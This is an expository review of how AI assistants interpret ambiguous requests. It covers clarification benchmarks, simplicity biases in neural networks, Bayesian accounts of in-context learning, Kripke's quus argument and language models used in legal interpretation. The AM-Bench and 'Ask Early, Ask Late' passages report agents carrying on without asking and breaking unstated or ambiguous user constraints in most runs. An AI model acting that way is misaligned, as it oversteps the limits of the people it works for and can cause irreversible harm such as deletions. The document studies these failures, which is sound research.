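How serious a mistake is also depends on whether the user can correct it. If telling the assistant to swap the coffee is only 1 unit of trouble for the user in total, a question that is 2 units of trouble is never worthwhile. A permanent deletion can't be corrected. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, include such corrections in a system called REVOIR. When simulated users could correct answers to ambiguous questions, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods tested needed more.

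REVOIR has a language model propose things the user might mean and rate in words how well each fits the conversation. It doesn't use the model's token probabilities as priors and likelihoods, because typos and text length often affect them without changing the meaning.

### Whether models ask when they should

Recent agents often carry on without asking for information they lack. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each attempted 100 office tasks that had information missing, and they could use a tool to question the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude asked, they first did so about halfway through the work on average, which would be too late if the agent had already deleted something.

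*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined which kinds of missing information matter. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 tasks. Each model ran in four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its context and runs its tools. The 20,160 runs included complete instructions and versions in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. The table shows some of the results.

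| Instructions | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% |

When the constraints were missing, agents finished as many tasks as before, but every completed run broke a constraint. This test is severe because agents were judged by rules they never saw, and a careful person might not have guessed all of them either. The ambiguous versions are a fairer test, and in those agents broke the rules in more than half of runs, although they obeyed them almost perfectly when they were clearly stated.

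Agents rarely asked about unclear constraints. Huang and colleagues estimated how often agents would have succeeded, meaning that they finished the task and obeyed the constraints, if every agent that asked had then performed as well as it did with complete instructions. The success rate rose from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 per cent when the constraints were missing. The rule for asking would predict this if agents don't notice that a limit might apply, because they would then give the harmful reading a probability near zero, and the risk of even a very serious mistake wouldn't prompt them to ask. Agents also asked more often in one harness (26.6 per cent of runs with incomplete instructions) than in the others (8.5 to 10.7 per cent).

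An assistant that questions every request would never miss a vague one, but it would also question clear ones unnecessarily. *CLEAT* (2026) therefore measures how often a model asks about vague instructions and how often it correctly judges whether any instruction, vague or clear, needs a question. The trained system it introduces scored 85.6 per cent on the first measure and 83.95 per cent on the second. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed considerably in how accurately they judged when to ask.

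A vague instruction may not need a clarifying question if the missing fact makes no difference to the plan. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) proposes a benchmark that tests this directly. It turns each decision into an optimisation problem, so that a program can calculate how much worse the plan would be without a given fact. It also includes matched cases in which the hidden fact doesn't change the best plan, so a good agent shouldn't ask.

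An assistant can ask fewer questions if it explicitly calculates the value of asking them. In ADAPT, a 2025 benchmark, an assistant prepares meals for simulated users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. A version of Llama 3.1 70B trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent of these preferences. REVOIR, which calculates the value of questions, used the same underlying model with a few example users in its prompt. It satisfied 56 to 59 per cent with about a fifth as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that REVOIR still needs testing with real people.

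More reasoning did not produce the same improvement. When the researchers increased the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-mini on ambiguous questions, it asked very few clarifying questions at any setting above "low", and its answers improved only modestly and unevenly. They suggest the model used the extra effort to compose a better answer, without checking whether it had understood the question.

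## Whether trained models prefer simple or customary readings

When an assistant doesn't ask what the user meant, its interpretation depends on how training has weighted the possible readings. The forum post about Siri predicted that this weighting would favour simple readings, because training favours functions with short descriptions. The weighting might instead favour customary readings, the ones people usually intended in the text the model learned from. For most requests, both tendencies lead to the same answer. A cup of coffee is easier to describe than a plantation in most languages, and people also ask for it far more often.

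### Random networks and trained ones

In *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) argued that many systems turn randomly chosen inputs into simple outputs much more often than into complicated ones. Their examples included a model of how RNA molecules fold. A neural network's parameters determine which function it computes from inputs to outputs. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019) applied the idea to this relationship between parameters and functions in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*.

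One of their networks took seven binary inputs and gave a yes-or-no answer. Seven bits have 128 combinations, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 possible lists. The researchers repeatedly set the parameters at random, without any training, and recorded which function the network computed. Some functions appeared vastly more often than they would if all were equally likely, and these had simple lists.

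Both papers counted a list as simple if it was compressible. Since nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, they used a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is related to the method behind zip files and roughly counts the new patterns as a program reads along a list. A list of 128 noes scores very low. But the score depends on the order of the 128 inputs. Shuffling them would make most of the simple lists look random, although the list of noes would stay simple. Counting upwards in binary is a natural order, but it is still a choice of reference language.

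In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees, Valle-Pérez and Louis asked whether this initial bias also explains what networks learn. They treated each function's frequency under random parameters as its prior, and combined it with how well the function fitted the training examples. This accurately predicted which functions the networks reached through ordinary training. Almost every function that fits the examples is complicated and gives arbitrary answers elsewhere, so without the bias a network would almost always learn one of those.

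These results support the forum post's claim about training, at least for small networks with yes-or-no outputs. One result for the *transformer*, the network design behind current language models, is less encouraging. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) set a transformer's parameters by hand so that it solved an algorithmic task in a simple way that also worked on new cases. They then defined a training objective that penalised complicated parameters as well as wrong answers. The handmade solution did well on this objective, but standard training methods failed to find it when they started from random parameters.

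The description length of a network's parameters also depends on the choice of prior. Shaw and colleagues prove that a large class of such priors gives equally good compression in the limit, up to an additive constant like the one in the invariance theorem.

### Inferring the task from a prompt

A trained model's parameters are fixed by the time it receives a request, so it has to make any further choice between readings while processing the prompt. A model can pick up a task from its prompt without any change to its parameters, which is called *in-context learning*. For example, a model given "sea: mer, bread: pain, milk:" will probably continue with "lait", although the prompt doesn't mention French.

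Xie, Raghunathan, Liang and Ma (2022) proposed treating this as Bayesian inference, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. On their account, a hidden concept ties each piece of text together, and the model's predictions average over the concepts that the prompt might reflect:

P(next word | prompt) = the sum, over every concept c, of P(next word | prompt, c) × P(c | prompt)

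The same formula applies to an ambiguous request, with readings in place of concepts. In this account, the prior comes from the training text, where some concepts are more common than others.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested how accurately a small transformer learns such a prior. They trained one model on flips of coins that were equally likely to have a 20 or 80 per cent chance of heads, and another on coins with every possible bias. Both models then predicted flips of coins with a bias of 20 or 80 per cent. Over 256 flips, the model trained on just the two biases did better by 2.293 bits. An ideal Bayesian who knew the right prior would have gained 2.290 bits over one who assumed that every bias was equally likely.

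The transformer also kept to its prior when the prior was wrong. In another test, each token stood for a pair of symbols from two independent sequences, and the researchers shuffled the labels without indicating this in the input. A Bayesian predictor that still assumed the old labels would lose about 2.24 more bits per token than one that knew the true source, however long the sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer was losing 2.31 more. A longer prompt can't correct a model whose training has ruled out the true explanation. Training on a large part of the internet rules out much less, but the resulting language model may still give a user's unusual meaning almost no weight.

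### A preference for simple rules without a simplicity prior

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained small transformers on sequences from *Markov chains*, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the last few. Half of the training sequences came from chains of order 1, where the next symbol depends on the last one, and half from chains of order 3, where it depends on the last three. Each chain had its own randomly drawn probabilities.

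Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the two older symbols make no difference, so a model could treat every sequence as order 3 without contradicting the data. To predict the next symbol, it would find earlier places where the last three symbols occurred together and count what followed. The trained transformer did this for order-3 sequences. For order-1 sequences it used the lower order, which was enough, and its predictions matched the counts for the last symbol alone.

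Bayes' rule explains this without any prior in favour of simple rules:

1. With V symbols, a chain of order s has V^s possible contexts. Each context needs V − 1 probabilities, because the last one follows from the others. The chain therefore has V^s(V − 1) adjustable numbers.
2. The probability that order s gives to a sequence is an average over every setting of those numbers. Statisticians call this average the *marginal likelihood*.
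3. After T symbols, only settings within roughly 1/√T of the best one still fit well. Each adjustable number therefore shrinks the average by a factor of about √T.
4. In logarithms, with the best setting's fit as the starting point,

log P(sequence | order s) ≈ log P(sequence | best setting) − ½ × V^s(V − 1) × log T

With two symbols, an order-1 chain has 2 adjustable numbers and an order-3 chain has 8. If an order-1 chain produced a sequence of 300 symbols, both orders fit it about equally well, but the six extra numbers reduce the odds for order 3 by a factor of about 300³, or 27 million. The penalty grows quickly with vocabulary size. With ten symbols, order 1 has 90 adjustable numbers and order 3 has 9,000.

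Both orders were equally common in training, so their priors cancel. Order 3 loses because it can produce many more kinds of sequence, so its probability is spread over all of them. "Powers of four" beat "square numbers" in the earlier example for the same reason, since it covered fewer numbers.

When the true order is 3, order 3 eventually scores better than a lower order, because the saving from its better fit grows in proportion to the number of symbols, T, while its penalty grows only with log T. Suppose the alphabet has two symbols, and order 3 saves a tenth of a bit per symbol but carries a penalty of 3 × log₂ T bits. After 100 symbols, it has saved 10 bits against a penalty of about 20, and the saving matches the penalty only after about 240 symbols. Similarly, a user whose examples follow a complicated rule would have to supply many of them before a Bayesian listener stopped preferring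 a simpler one.

The preference for the simpler rule depends on training. When Deora and colleagues trained models on order-3 chains alone, the models still used the last three symbols on order-1 sequences and no longer preferred the simpler rule. The models trained on orders 1 and 3 had not learned a general rule of using the lowest order that fitted. On order-2 sequences, which were absent from their training data, their predictions were roughly as close to order-3 counts as to order-2 counts. On order-4 sequences, they used order-3 counts.

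Models learned the order-1 rule even when only a tenth of the training sequences came from order-1 chains, but as that share rose, they had more difficulty learning the order-3 rule and tended to use the simpler one everywhere. Larger training batches reduced the problem. Simple rules therefore seem to be easier to learn as well as favoured by Bayes' rule, and an uncommon, complicated reading would be at a disadvantage for both reasons.

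The same paper tested GPT-4 on strings of five to seven bits. In one set of prompts, every example fitted two rules, "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three particular bits". When then asked about a string for which the two rules gave different results, GPT-4's answers followed the copying rule. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed with that rule more often.

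The Markov-chain argument doesn't fully explain GPT-4's preference for copying. Both rules give every label in the ambiguous examples a probability of one, so they fit equally well, and neither has any probabilities to adjust. The preference has to come mostly from GPT-4's prior over rules. That prior might favour short rules, but copying is probably also much more common in text than majority votes over scattered positions, and the test can't distinguish these explanations.

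### The complexity of what a model learns

Bayesian reasoning can also describe training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers trained on a fixed number of tasks, such as predicting draws from a set of urns with different mixtures of coloured balls. It compares each model with two ideal strategies. A *memorising* strategy assumes that the current urn is one seen in training. A *generalising* strategy assumes only that the urn comes from the same wider distribution, and estimates its mixture from the balls drawn so far.

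Memorising gives better predictions on the training urns, but it requires storing them all. The researchers gave each strategy Q a prior based on its complexity K(Q):

P(Q) ∝ 2^(−K(Q)^β)

They estimated K(Q) by running several compression programs on the strategy's code and data and taking the smallest result. The log odds in favour of memorising after N steps of training are then

γ × N^(1−α) × (loss saved by memorising) − (extra complexity of memorising)

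The extra complexity is the difference between the two values of K^β, multiplied by log 2 to match the units of the other term. Three numbers come from fitting the formula to the models' behaviour. α determines how quickly the evidence accumulates, γ sets its scale, and β controls how strongly complexity counts.

Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the formula favours generalising. As N grows, the reduction in loss from memorising can outweigh this term, and the model shifts to memorising. The shift comes later when there are more tasks to store. The formula closely matched the transformers' predictions in three settings, with a mean R² of 0.97 in linear regression, a mean rank correlation of 0.97 in the urn experiments, and a mean agreement of 0.92 in a classification task.

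The formula fits impressively well with only three adjustable numbers, and removing its assumptions made the fit worse. But Wurgaft and colleagues assumed a bias towards simplicity and did not test it separately. The strength of that bias also depends on β, which they fitted to the data. If the generalising strategy compresses to 1,000 bits and the memorising one to 10,000, the prior favours generalising by 9,000 bits when β is 1, but by only about 68 when β is 0.5. Compressed length alone therefore doesn't determine how much simplicity matters, even once the compressors are chosen.

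As the researchers widened the networks, the networks memorised more and the best-fitting β fell. The researchers suggest that larger models may penalise complexity less. Nobody has shown that this holds for language models, but if it did, larger ones would favour readings found in their training data more strongly. That would usually help with a request for coffee, but it might not if the user has unusual habits.

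### Finding the simplest explanation in words

A model may be unable to state a simple rule even if its predictions follow one. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) gave models short descriptions of invented worlds, with some facts missing, and asked for hypotheses that would explain a list of observations. For example, if Amy, Sally and Polly are all cats and all cute, "all cats are cute" explains all three observations. The actual tests used made-up categories such as "wumpus", so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew, and arranged them in trees of up to four levels.

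The researchers scored the answers in three ways. *Weak accuracy* is the proportion of answers that explain every observation. *Strong accuracy* is the proportion that match the simplest explanation exactly. *Quality* is the average number of times the explanations use each hypothesis, divided by the same average for the simplest set. In their example, the simplest set has three hypotheses used nine times in total, an average of three. Another valid set has five hypotheses used ten times, an average of two, so its quality is 2/3.

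When only one hypothesis was missing and the tree had one level, every model scored above 80 per cent on both kinds of accuracy. With several hypotheses missing, accuracy fell below 50 per cent for nearly all models once the tree had two levels. At four levels, models still explained all the observations at least 20 per cent of the time but rarely found the simplest explanation. GPT-5.4 and o3, which are trained to reason at length, did much better than Llama 3 70B. The two reasoning models' weak accuracy was often nearly perfect on the shallower trees, but their strong accuracy was lower and fell faster as the trees got deeper.

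This may not conflict with GPT-4's preference for copying the first bit, because the tasks differ. In the bit-string test, GPT-4 only had to predict the next label, while Sun and Saparov required models to search a category tree and write down what they found. Some models repeated an observation as its own explanation, and others reversed a rule, turning "all cats are mammals" into "all mammals are cats". These errors look more like failures of search than a preference for complicated explanations. Asking a model to choose between two valid sets of hypotheses would test its preference more directly.

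The same difficulty may arise when an assistant interprets requests. If the reading that makes sense of everything a user has said is hard to find, the model may instead rely on piecemeal assumptions that technically fit.

### Ambiguous instructions and sentences

The first experiments with ordinary language used much weaker models. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduced AmbiBench, a test in which people and models labelled sentences X or Y. "The duck is in the canyon" might get an X because it mentions an animal or because it mentions an outdoor location. When people were given two examples and an instruction that did not reveal the relevant category, both rules fitted, and they generally scored about 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

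The one exception involved sentences that differed in whether they contained a proper noun and whether they contained a negation, such as "Paul Atreides may not be in the film studio". When the hidden rule concerned negation, people were right every time. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation is especially noticeable to people, and the models showed no such tendency. Description length does not easily explain the result, because "contains a negation" is no shorter than "contains a proper noun", so a listener who wants to match human readings has to know what people notice.

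When the instruction named the category, people were almost perfect. The only models that came close were both among the largest and trained on human feedback. Feedback training reduced one smaller model's accuracy when the task had to be learned from examples. Further training on a few ambiguous prompts greatly improved a base model, but the same amount of training on unambiguous prompts did not. Training can therefore teach a general skill of working out which task someone means, separately from any preference between particular tasks.

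Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme (2023), in *Zero and Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs*, asked models to translate ambiguous sentences into logical formulas. For example, in "The boy saw the man with the telescope", either the boy used the telescope or the man was holding it. The prompts explained how to translate each part of the sentence but included no sentence with the same ambiguity. Models that translated correctly usually gave only one of the two readings, and it tended to be the one people chose. Even their five most probable outputs were mostly variations on a single reading.

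The formulas make it possible to check whether models were choosing the shorter description. For the telescope sentence, GPT-3.5 nearly always gave the reading in which the boy used the telescope. That formula is shorter, because the other one needs an extra clause saying that the man had the telescope. But GPT-3.5 was just as consistent with "every cow saw a dog", which can mean that the cows all saw the same dog or that each may have seen a different one. It chose the second reading, and length can't explain that choice, because the two formulas contain the same symbols in a different order. Custom could explain it, and so could word order, since "every" and "a" appear in the same order in this formula as in the sentence.

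The study also compared Llama-13B, a base model, with Vicuna-13B, an instruction-tuned version of it. Llama couldn't translate either reading correctly, while Vicuna often translated one. Tuning improved the model at the task but didn't make it represent both readings. Instruction tuning may also make the weight given to each reading more extreme, as Nguyen and colleagues suspected in their study of common sense. But it can't be the only cause, because most of the other models were base models and often gave one reading nearly all the weight.

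Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the frequency of each reading in the prompt had a clear effect on models' answers. They gave the models conflicting examples, some pairing a kind of sentence with one reading and some pairing it with the other. As they varied the proportions, several models' answers shifted to roughly match. The complexity of the sentences and formulas did not change, so only the proportions could have caused the shift.

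More recent models can use common sense to rule out readings. In *It Depends*, Ellinger and Groh (2025) had users mention two things, such as a helicopter and a drum, and then ask "Why can it fly?" Five models, in five languages, gave acceptable answers at least 90 per cent of the time. An answer could pass even if it also discussed the drum, and DeepSeek v3 discussed the helicopter alone in only 59 per cent of its answers.

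When the conversation also mentioned an owl, "it" had two plausible meanings. An answer counted as acceptable if it covered both, hedged, or asked which one the user meant. In English, GPT-4o's answers were acceptable 81 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o-mini stayed below 13 per cent in every language. Acceptable answers became much less common when the instruction "Respond in simple language" was added. The best average fell from 70 per cent, for Qwen3-32B, to 38 per cent, for DeepSeek v3, and about 97 per cent of all the models' responses answered directly.

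Asking for simple language changed how openly the models handled the ambiguity, even though it doesn't indicate whether the user means the helicopter or the owl. Measurements of a model's preferred reading can therefore depend on the requested style of reply. A researcher who used only the simple-language prompts would conclude that these models were far more certain than the ordinary prompts suggest.

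### A speaker whose habits differ

People can also learn that a particular speaker doesn't follow the usual conventions. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Contextual Inference Fails* with a game in which two fictional speakers give instructions for stacking coloured blocks. One instruction is to stack three green blocks and then build a yellow stack beside them. It doesn't give the height of the yellow stack, and most people assume three blocks.

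That kind of assumption is always right for one speaker, Pragmatic Pia, but wrong for eight of the twelve incomplete instructions from the other, Literal Lisa. Lisa's complete instructions are reliable. After every turn, the builder learns what the speaker had in mind and can adapt.

The researchers tested three models from 2025. In one experiment, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. In another, they could ask questions but lost 5 points for each one. They gained 10 points for a correct structure and lost 10 for a wrong one. The table gives the average number of questions per set of 20 instructions.

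| Model | Usual assumption, Pia | Usual assumption, Lisa | Fall in confidence with Lisa | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.4% | 92.4% | 0.1 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 70% | 0.28 | 11.75 | 12 |

The models carried over the height or colour of the previous stack without being told to, so they already had this convention before the task. They differed in how readily they gave it up. GPT-5.1's confidence fell with Lisa and recovered with Pia, much as people's did. Gemini's answers suggested a mistrust of Lisa that carried over to Pia, which was unusual among people. Claude hardly distinguished between the speakers. People's confidence fell more with Lisa than any model's did.

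When the models could ask questions, they made little use of what they had learned. A perfect player would ask Lisa about all twelve incomplete instructions and Pia about none. GPT-5.1 asked almost nothing, and the other two models asked both speakers about equally often. In a version of the game for people, 40 of the 80 participants typed at least one question. They asked on 37.1 per cent of turns with Lisa and 27.5 per cent with Pia, even though they never got an answer. They lost no points for asking, so their total number of questions can't be compared with the models', but the difference between the speakers can.

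When Bila and colleagues asked the models to compare the two speakers, the models answered that Lisa left out information more often. Both speakers left out the same amount, but they differed in whether the usual assumption worked. In terms of Bayes' rule, the models detected a problem with Lisa's instructions but attributed it to the wrong part of the likelihood.

The stacking convention could reflect either simplicity or custom. "The same height again" is about the shortest way to specify the yellow stack given the green one, so the yellow stack's conditional complexity is low. But people playing similar games also rely on this convention, and language models were presumably trained on many conversations that use it.

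### An experiment to separate the explanations

Most of the tests with language models share this difficulty. Copying the first bit and using a telescope to see someone are both short to describe and probably common in text. Instruction tuning could also cause the preference, and many of the tests included only tuned models. Calling whichever reading the models prefer "simple" would just restate the preference, as Carlsmith's objection to trivial simplicity implies.

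The experiments on Markov chains and coins avoided the problem because the researchers controlled everything the models learned from. A similar experiment could use requests. Researchers would train a model on a large body of generated text containing an invented verb, "dax". In some documents, to dax a list would mean to reverse it, so 4, 7, 9 becomes 9, 7, 4. In the others, it would mean to reverse the list and then swap the first two items, which gives 7, 9, 4. The researchers would then ask the model to dax a new list with no further context. Both readings produce exactly one answer for each list, so neither gains an advantage from having fewer adjustable numbers.

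The researchers would train separate models on text with different proportions of the two meanings. The table shows how often each model would simply reverse the list under three hypotheses. In the third column, simplicity multiplies the odds of this reading by four. In the last column, the odds initially depend only on frequency, but instruction tuning then cubes them, which strengthens the model's existing preference regardless of which meaning is simpler.

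| Share of text in which "dax" means "reverse" | Frequency alone | Frequency and simplicity | Frequency, then tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 31% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99.9% |

The middle row is the most useful because both readings are equally frequent there. Testing each model before and after instruction tuning would show what tuning adds, provided the tuning data never mentions daxing. If, for example, the figure in that row rose from 50 to 80 per cent only after tuning, tuning would have introduced a preference for the simpler reading.

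A second body of text could make the other operation easier to describe. It would have a common one-word name for "reverse and swap the first two", but no word for plain reversal, which writers would have to spell out step by step. If the preference in the middle row switched to the operation with the short name, what counts as simple for the model would depend on the vocabulary it had learned. If the model still preferred plain reversal, the preference would more probably come from the network's design or the way it was trained.

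The result might not hold for larger models. The complexity penalty that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted became weaker as networks grew wider, so a four-to-one preference for simple readings in a small model could be much weaker in a commercial one. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with models of several sizes. If a model's training text is public, they could also compare the readings the model prefers for real phrases with how often each reading occurs in that text, but they would first have to decide what the writers of those phrases meant.

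## What makes a reading correct

Researchers need a standard of correctness to decide what a writer meant by a phrase. At least three are available, and they can give different answers.

Suppose Maya, who runs a small office, tells an AI assistant that she is behind on her work and types, "Cancel my meetings on Thursday." She meant to type "Tuesday", the day of her budget review. Her Thursday calendar shows two staff meetings and a parents' meeting at her son's school.

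| Standard | What the assistant should cancel | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| What the speaker intended | Tuesday's budget review | Ask Maya |
| What the words publicly mean | All three of Thursday's meetings | Ask English speakers what the sentence covers |
| What a reasonable hearer would take them to mean | Thursday's two staff meetings | Ask people who have seen her messages and calendar |

An assistant that cancels the two staff meetings is right by the third standard and wrong by the other two. Maya would be annoyed, but she would probably blame herself.

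The choice of standard also affects how to score a prior. If one in fifty people who send such a message type the wrong day, a prior that gives a slip a probability of 0.02 is accurate by the first standard, even though it favours the wrong reading in Maya's case. By the third standard that reading is correct, because a reasonable hearer with no sign of a slip would take "Thursday" to mean Thursday.

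The user's intention seems the obvious standard for a correct reading, since Maya wants the assistant to cancel the meeting she had in mind. This standard assumes that there is a fact about what she meant.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke questioned that assumption in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), using an argument he drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. It depends on an invented operation called *quus*:

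x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose Maya has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 plus 57, and she answers 125.
2. A sceptic suggests that she has always meant quus by "plus". If so, the answer that fits her past meaning is 5.
3. Her past answers can't refute the sceptic, because plus and quus give the same result for every sum she has done.
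4. Her past instructions to herself can't either. If she learned to add by counting two heaps together, the sceptic can claim that by "count" she meant "quount", which gives 5 when either heap has 57 or more things in it. Any further explanation uses words that the sceptic can reinterpret in the same way.
5. A feeling or mental picture that accompanied her sums would also fit both operations.
6. So nothing in her behaviour or her mind makes it true that she meant plus. The same reasoning applies to what she means today.

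Goodman's grue puzzle is about which prediction the evidence supports. Kripke's sceptic goes further, claiming that even if we knew everything about Maya's past, including her thoughts, we wouldn't find the fact that she meant plus.

A description-length prior seems to provide an easy way to choose plus over quus. The ordinary definition of quus is the definition of plus with an added exception. If the exception takes 15 bits, plus is about 33,000 times as probable as quus under the prior.

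Kripke considered the appeal to simplicity and rejected it. He mentioned the worry that a Martian might find quus simpler, but his main objection would apply even if everyone agreed on a measure of simplicity. Simplicity can help us choose between two theories about electrons that fit the same experiments, because there is a fact about electrons that we can't see. A being who could see electrons directly wouldn't need simplicity. The sceptic claims that such a being would find no corresponding fact in Maya's case. If that is right, odds of 33,000 to one don't help, because there is no fact for them to be about.

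A defender of simplicity could go further and claim that what a person means is the simplest rule that fits their usage. Simplicity would then be part of the definition of meaning, instead of evidence about it. Kripke's objection doesn't refute this claim, but the claim makes meaning depend on the reference language. If the reference language had a short command for quus and none for plus, Maya would have meant quus all along, even with exactly the same history. The defender would need to explain why one particular reference language determines what she meant.

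### Three replies to the sceptic

One reply is that Maya meant plus because she was *disposed* to answer 125, whether or not anyone had asked. We would check the Thursday request in a similar way. If the assistant had asked, "Do you mean Tuesday?", she would have said yes.

The main difficulty is that people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry would answer 115. On this account, they are correctly computing a different function rather than adding badly. It doesn't help to say that they would answer 125 under ideal conditions, because to choose the right conditions we would already have to know that they meant plus. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that the same problem arises for goals.

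Kripke added that meaning something concerns how a person *should* answer, while a disposition concerns only how they would. He also pointed out that dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime.

Kripke, in a reply he attributed to Wittgenstein, accepted that no fact about Maya alone makes her mean plus. But her community can still properly describe her as meaning plus if her answers generally agree with theirs, and treat her as mistaken when one doesn't. This explains how we can correct someone who forgets to carry.

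Other philosophers have considered a stronger version, in which the community's agreement fixes the meaning. Paul Boghossian objected in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989) that communities make mistakes too. On a dark night, a cow may look so much like a horse that anyone would call it a horse. If agreement fixed what "horse" means, everyone who called the cow a horse would be right.

David Lewis replied that plus is a more natural operation than quus, so it is the better candidate for what Maya meant. This gives the sceptic a fact independent of Maya's behaviour and community. The main objection is that it doesn't explain why naturalness should determine what she means. Some people do mean rules like quus. For example, a shop might charge for delivery in proportion to weight below 57 kilograms and a flat five pounds above that. Lewis could answer that a person's use of a word can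 outweigh naturalness, but the sceptic chose a case in which Maya's use fits both plus and quus.

Hardly any user means quus, so an assistant loses little by ignoring the possibility. The replies to the quus problem matter more when researchers measure whether a reading is correct. A researcher who asks Maya what she meant is relying on her dispositions, while one who surveys other speakers is relying on communal practice, and each might reject the other's standard.

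### Testing model probabilities in court

Courts have to choose a standard to decide a case. American judges often look for a text's *ordinary meaning*, which is how ordinary speakers would understand it. They consult dictionaries, collections of texts and sometimes surveys. Some lawyers have proposed language models as another source of evidence, and the results of trying them show whether a model's probabilities can serve as a neutral measure of meaning.

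*Generative Interpretation* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2024) begins with an insurance dispute after Hurricane Katrina. Policies in New Orleans excluded damage from a "flood", and policyholders argued that the word might not cover water released by human negligence. A federal appeals court decided that the word covered any inundation, whatever the cause. Although the court had consulted four dictionaries, an encyclopedia, two treatises and many earlier cases, critics accused it of favouring business.

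Arbel and Hoffman tried a cheaper method. They used ten models to turn the policy's exclusion clause, and phrases for various causes of damage, into *embeddings*, which are long lists of numbers that place related phrases close together. They then ranked the causes by their distance from the clause. Natural and human causes of flooding were mixed together in the ranking, which they took as support for the court. Two unrelated phrases, "police" and "tears of joy", were further away, as expected.

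Their argument is mostly practical. Interpretation already amounts to predicting what the parties would have said they meant, and the existing methods are slow, expensive and open to bias. A model can make this prediction cheaply, and anyone can rerun the code. They consider such predictions good enough for many cases, but warn that a sensible result isn't necessarily a correct one and leave the final decision to judges.

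Arbel and Hoffman's proposal uses two of the three standards. They want to predict the parties' intention, but a model trained on general text mostly provides evidence about public usage. Public usage is a good guide to intention only if the parties used words in the usual way.

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that such methods have two gaps to close. One is reliability, meaning that irrelevant changes to the method shouldn't change the answer. The other is whether the method measures linguistic meaning at all.

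Grimmelmann and colleagues reran the flood analysis with the same models and phrases, but changed the point from which the embeddings are compared and the way the distances are rescaled, two settings that Arbel and Hoffman hadn't discussed. Changing the scale weakened the original result. Changing the point of comparison made the chart fail its own check with unrelated phrases. With both changes, the chart no longer mixed natural and human causes, which reversed the conclusion. Grimmelmann and colleagues regard all the settings as reasonable.

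Their second case is a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of a marriage up to when a divorce petition was filed. The wife filed, withdrew the petition, and filed again several years later. Millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Arbel and Hoffman had asked a model which one did and looked at its probabilities for the words "first" and "second" in its answer. The table shows what happened when Grimmelmann and colleagues varied the test.

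| Version of the test | Result |
|---|---|
| Original OpenAI model | "Second" more than 100 times as likely as "first" |
| A later version of that model | "First" more than twice as likely as "second" |
| GPT-3.5, when its answer begins "the date of the" | "Second" five times as likely as "first" |
| GPT-3.5, with the options labelled A and B | A has a probability of 91%, whichever filing it stands for |
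| GPT-4 Turbo, when Jennie files and Mark pays | 18.3% chance of immediately choosing the second filing |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with the names swapped | 49.0% chance of immediately choosing the second filing |

None of these changes affects what the agreement means. The probability of "second" is only the chance that this word comes next in one sentence, not the total probability of all answers that support that reading.

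Even the word "probability" can refer to different things. In one of Arbel and Hoffman's examples, ChatGPT wrote that most policyholders would expect a policy to cover burglary, and gave its confidence as "90%". Grimmelmann and colleagues inspected the model's calculation and found that its probability of writing "90%" at that point was about 54 per cent. Neither number is the proportion of policyholders who would expect to be covered, which would take a survey to measure.

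Judge Kevin Newsom used a simpler method in a 2024 case about whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered installing a trampoline. He had someone ask ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of the word, and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. The answer was yes. Grimmelmann and colleagues put the same pair of questions to a version of GPT-3.5 1,000 times. The answer was yes 12.4 per cent of the time, no 7.8 per cent of the time, and otherwise indefinite. When they worded the first question as "whats landscaping mean?", yes fell to 6.6 per cent and no rose to 42.4 per cent.

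Those examples come from a few disputes. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 138 invented insurance claims. In one claim, a minor car accident damages a satellite navigation device, and the question is whether the device counts as a car "accessory". The researchers asked about each claim in nine ways. In some versions, they asked whether the person was covered, ending with "yes or no" or "no or yes". In others, they asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the person was, or was not, covered.

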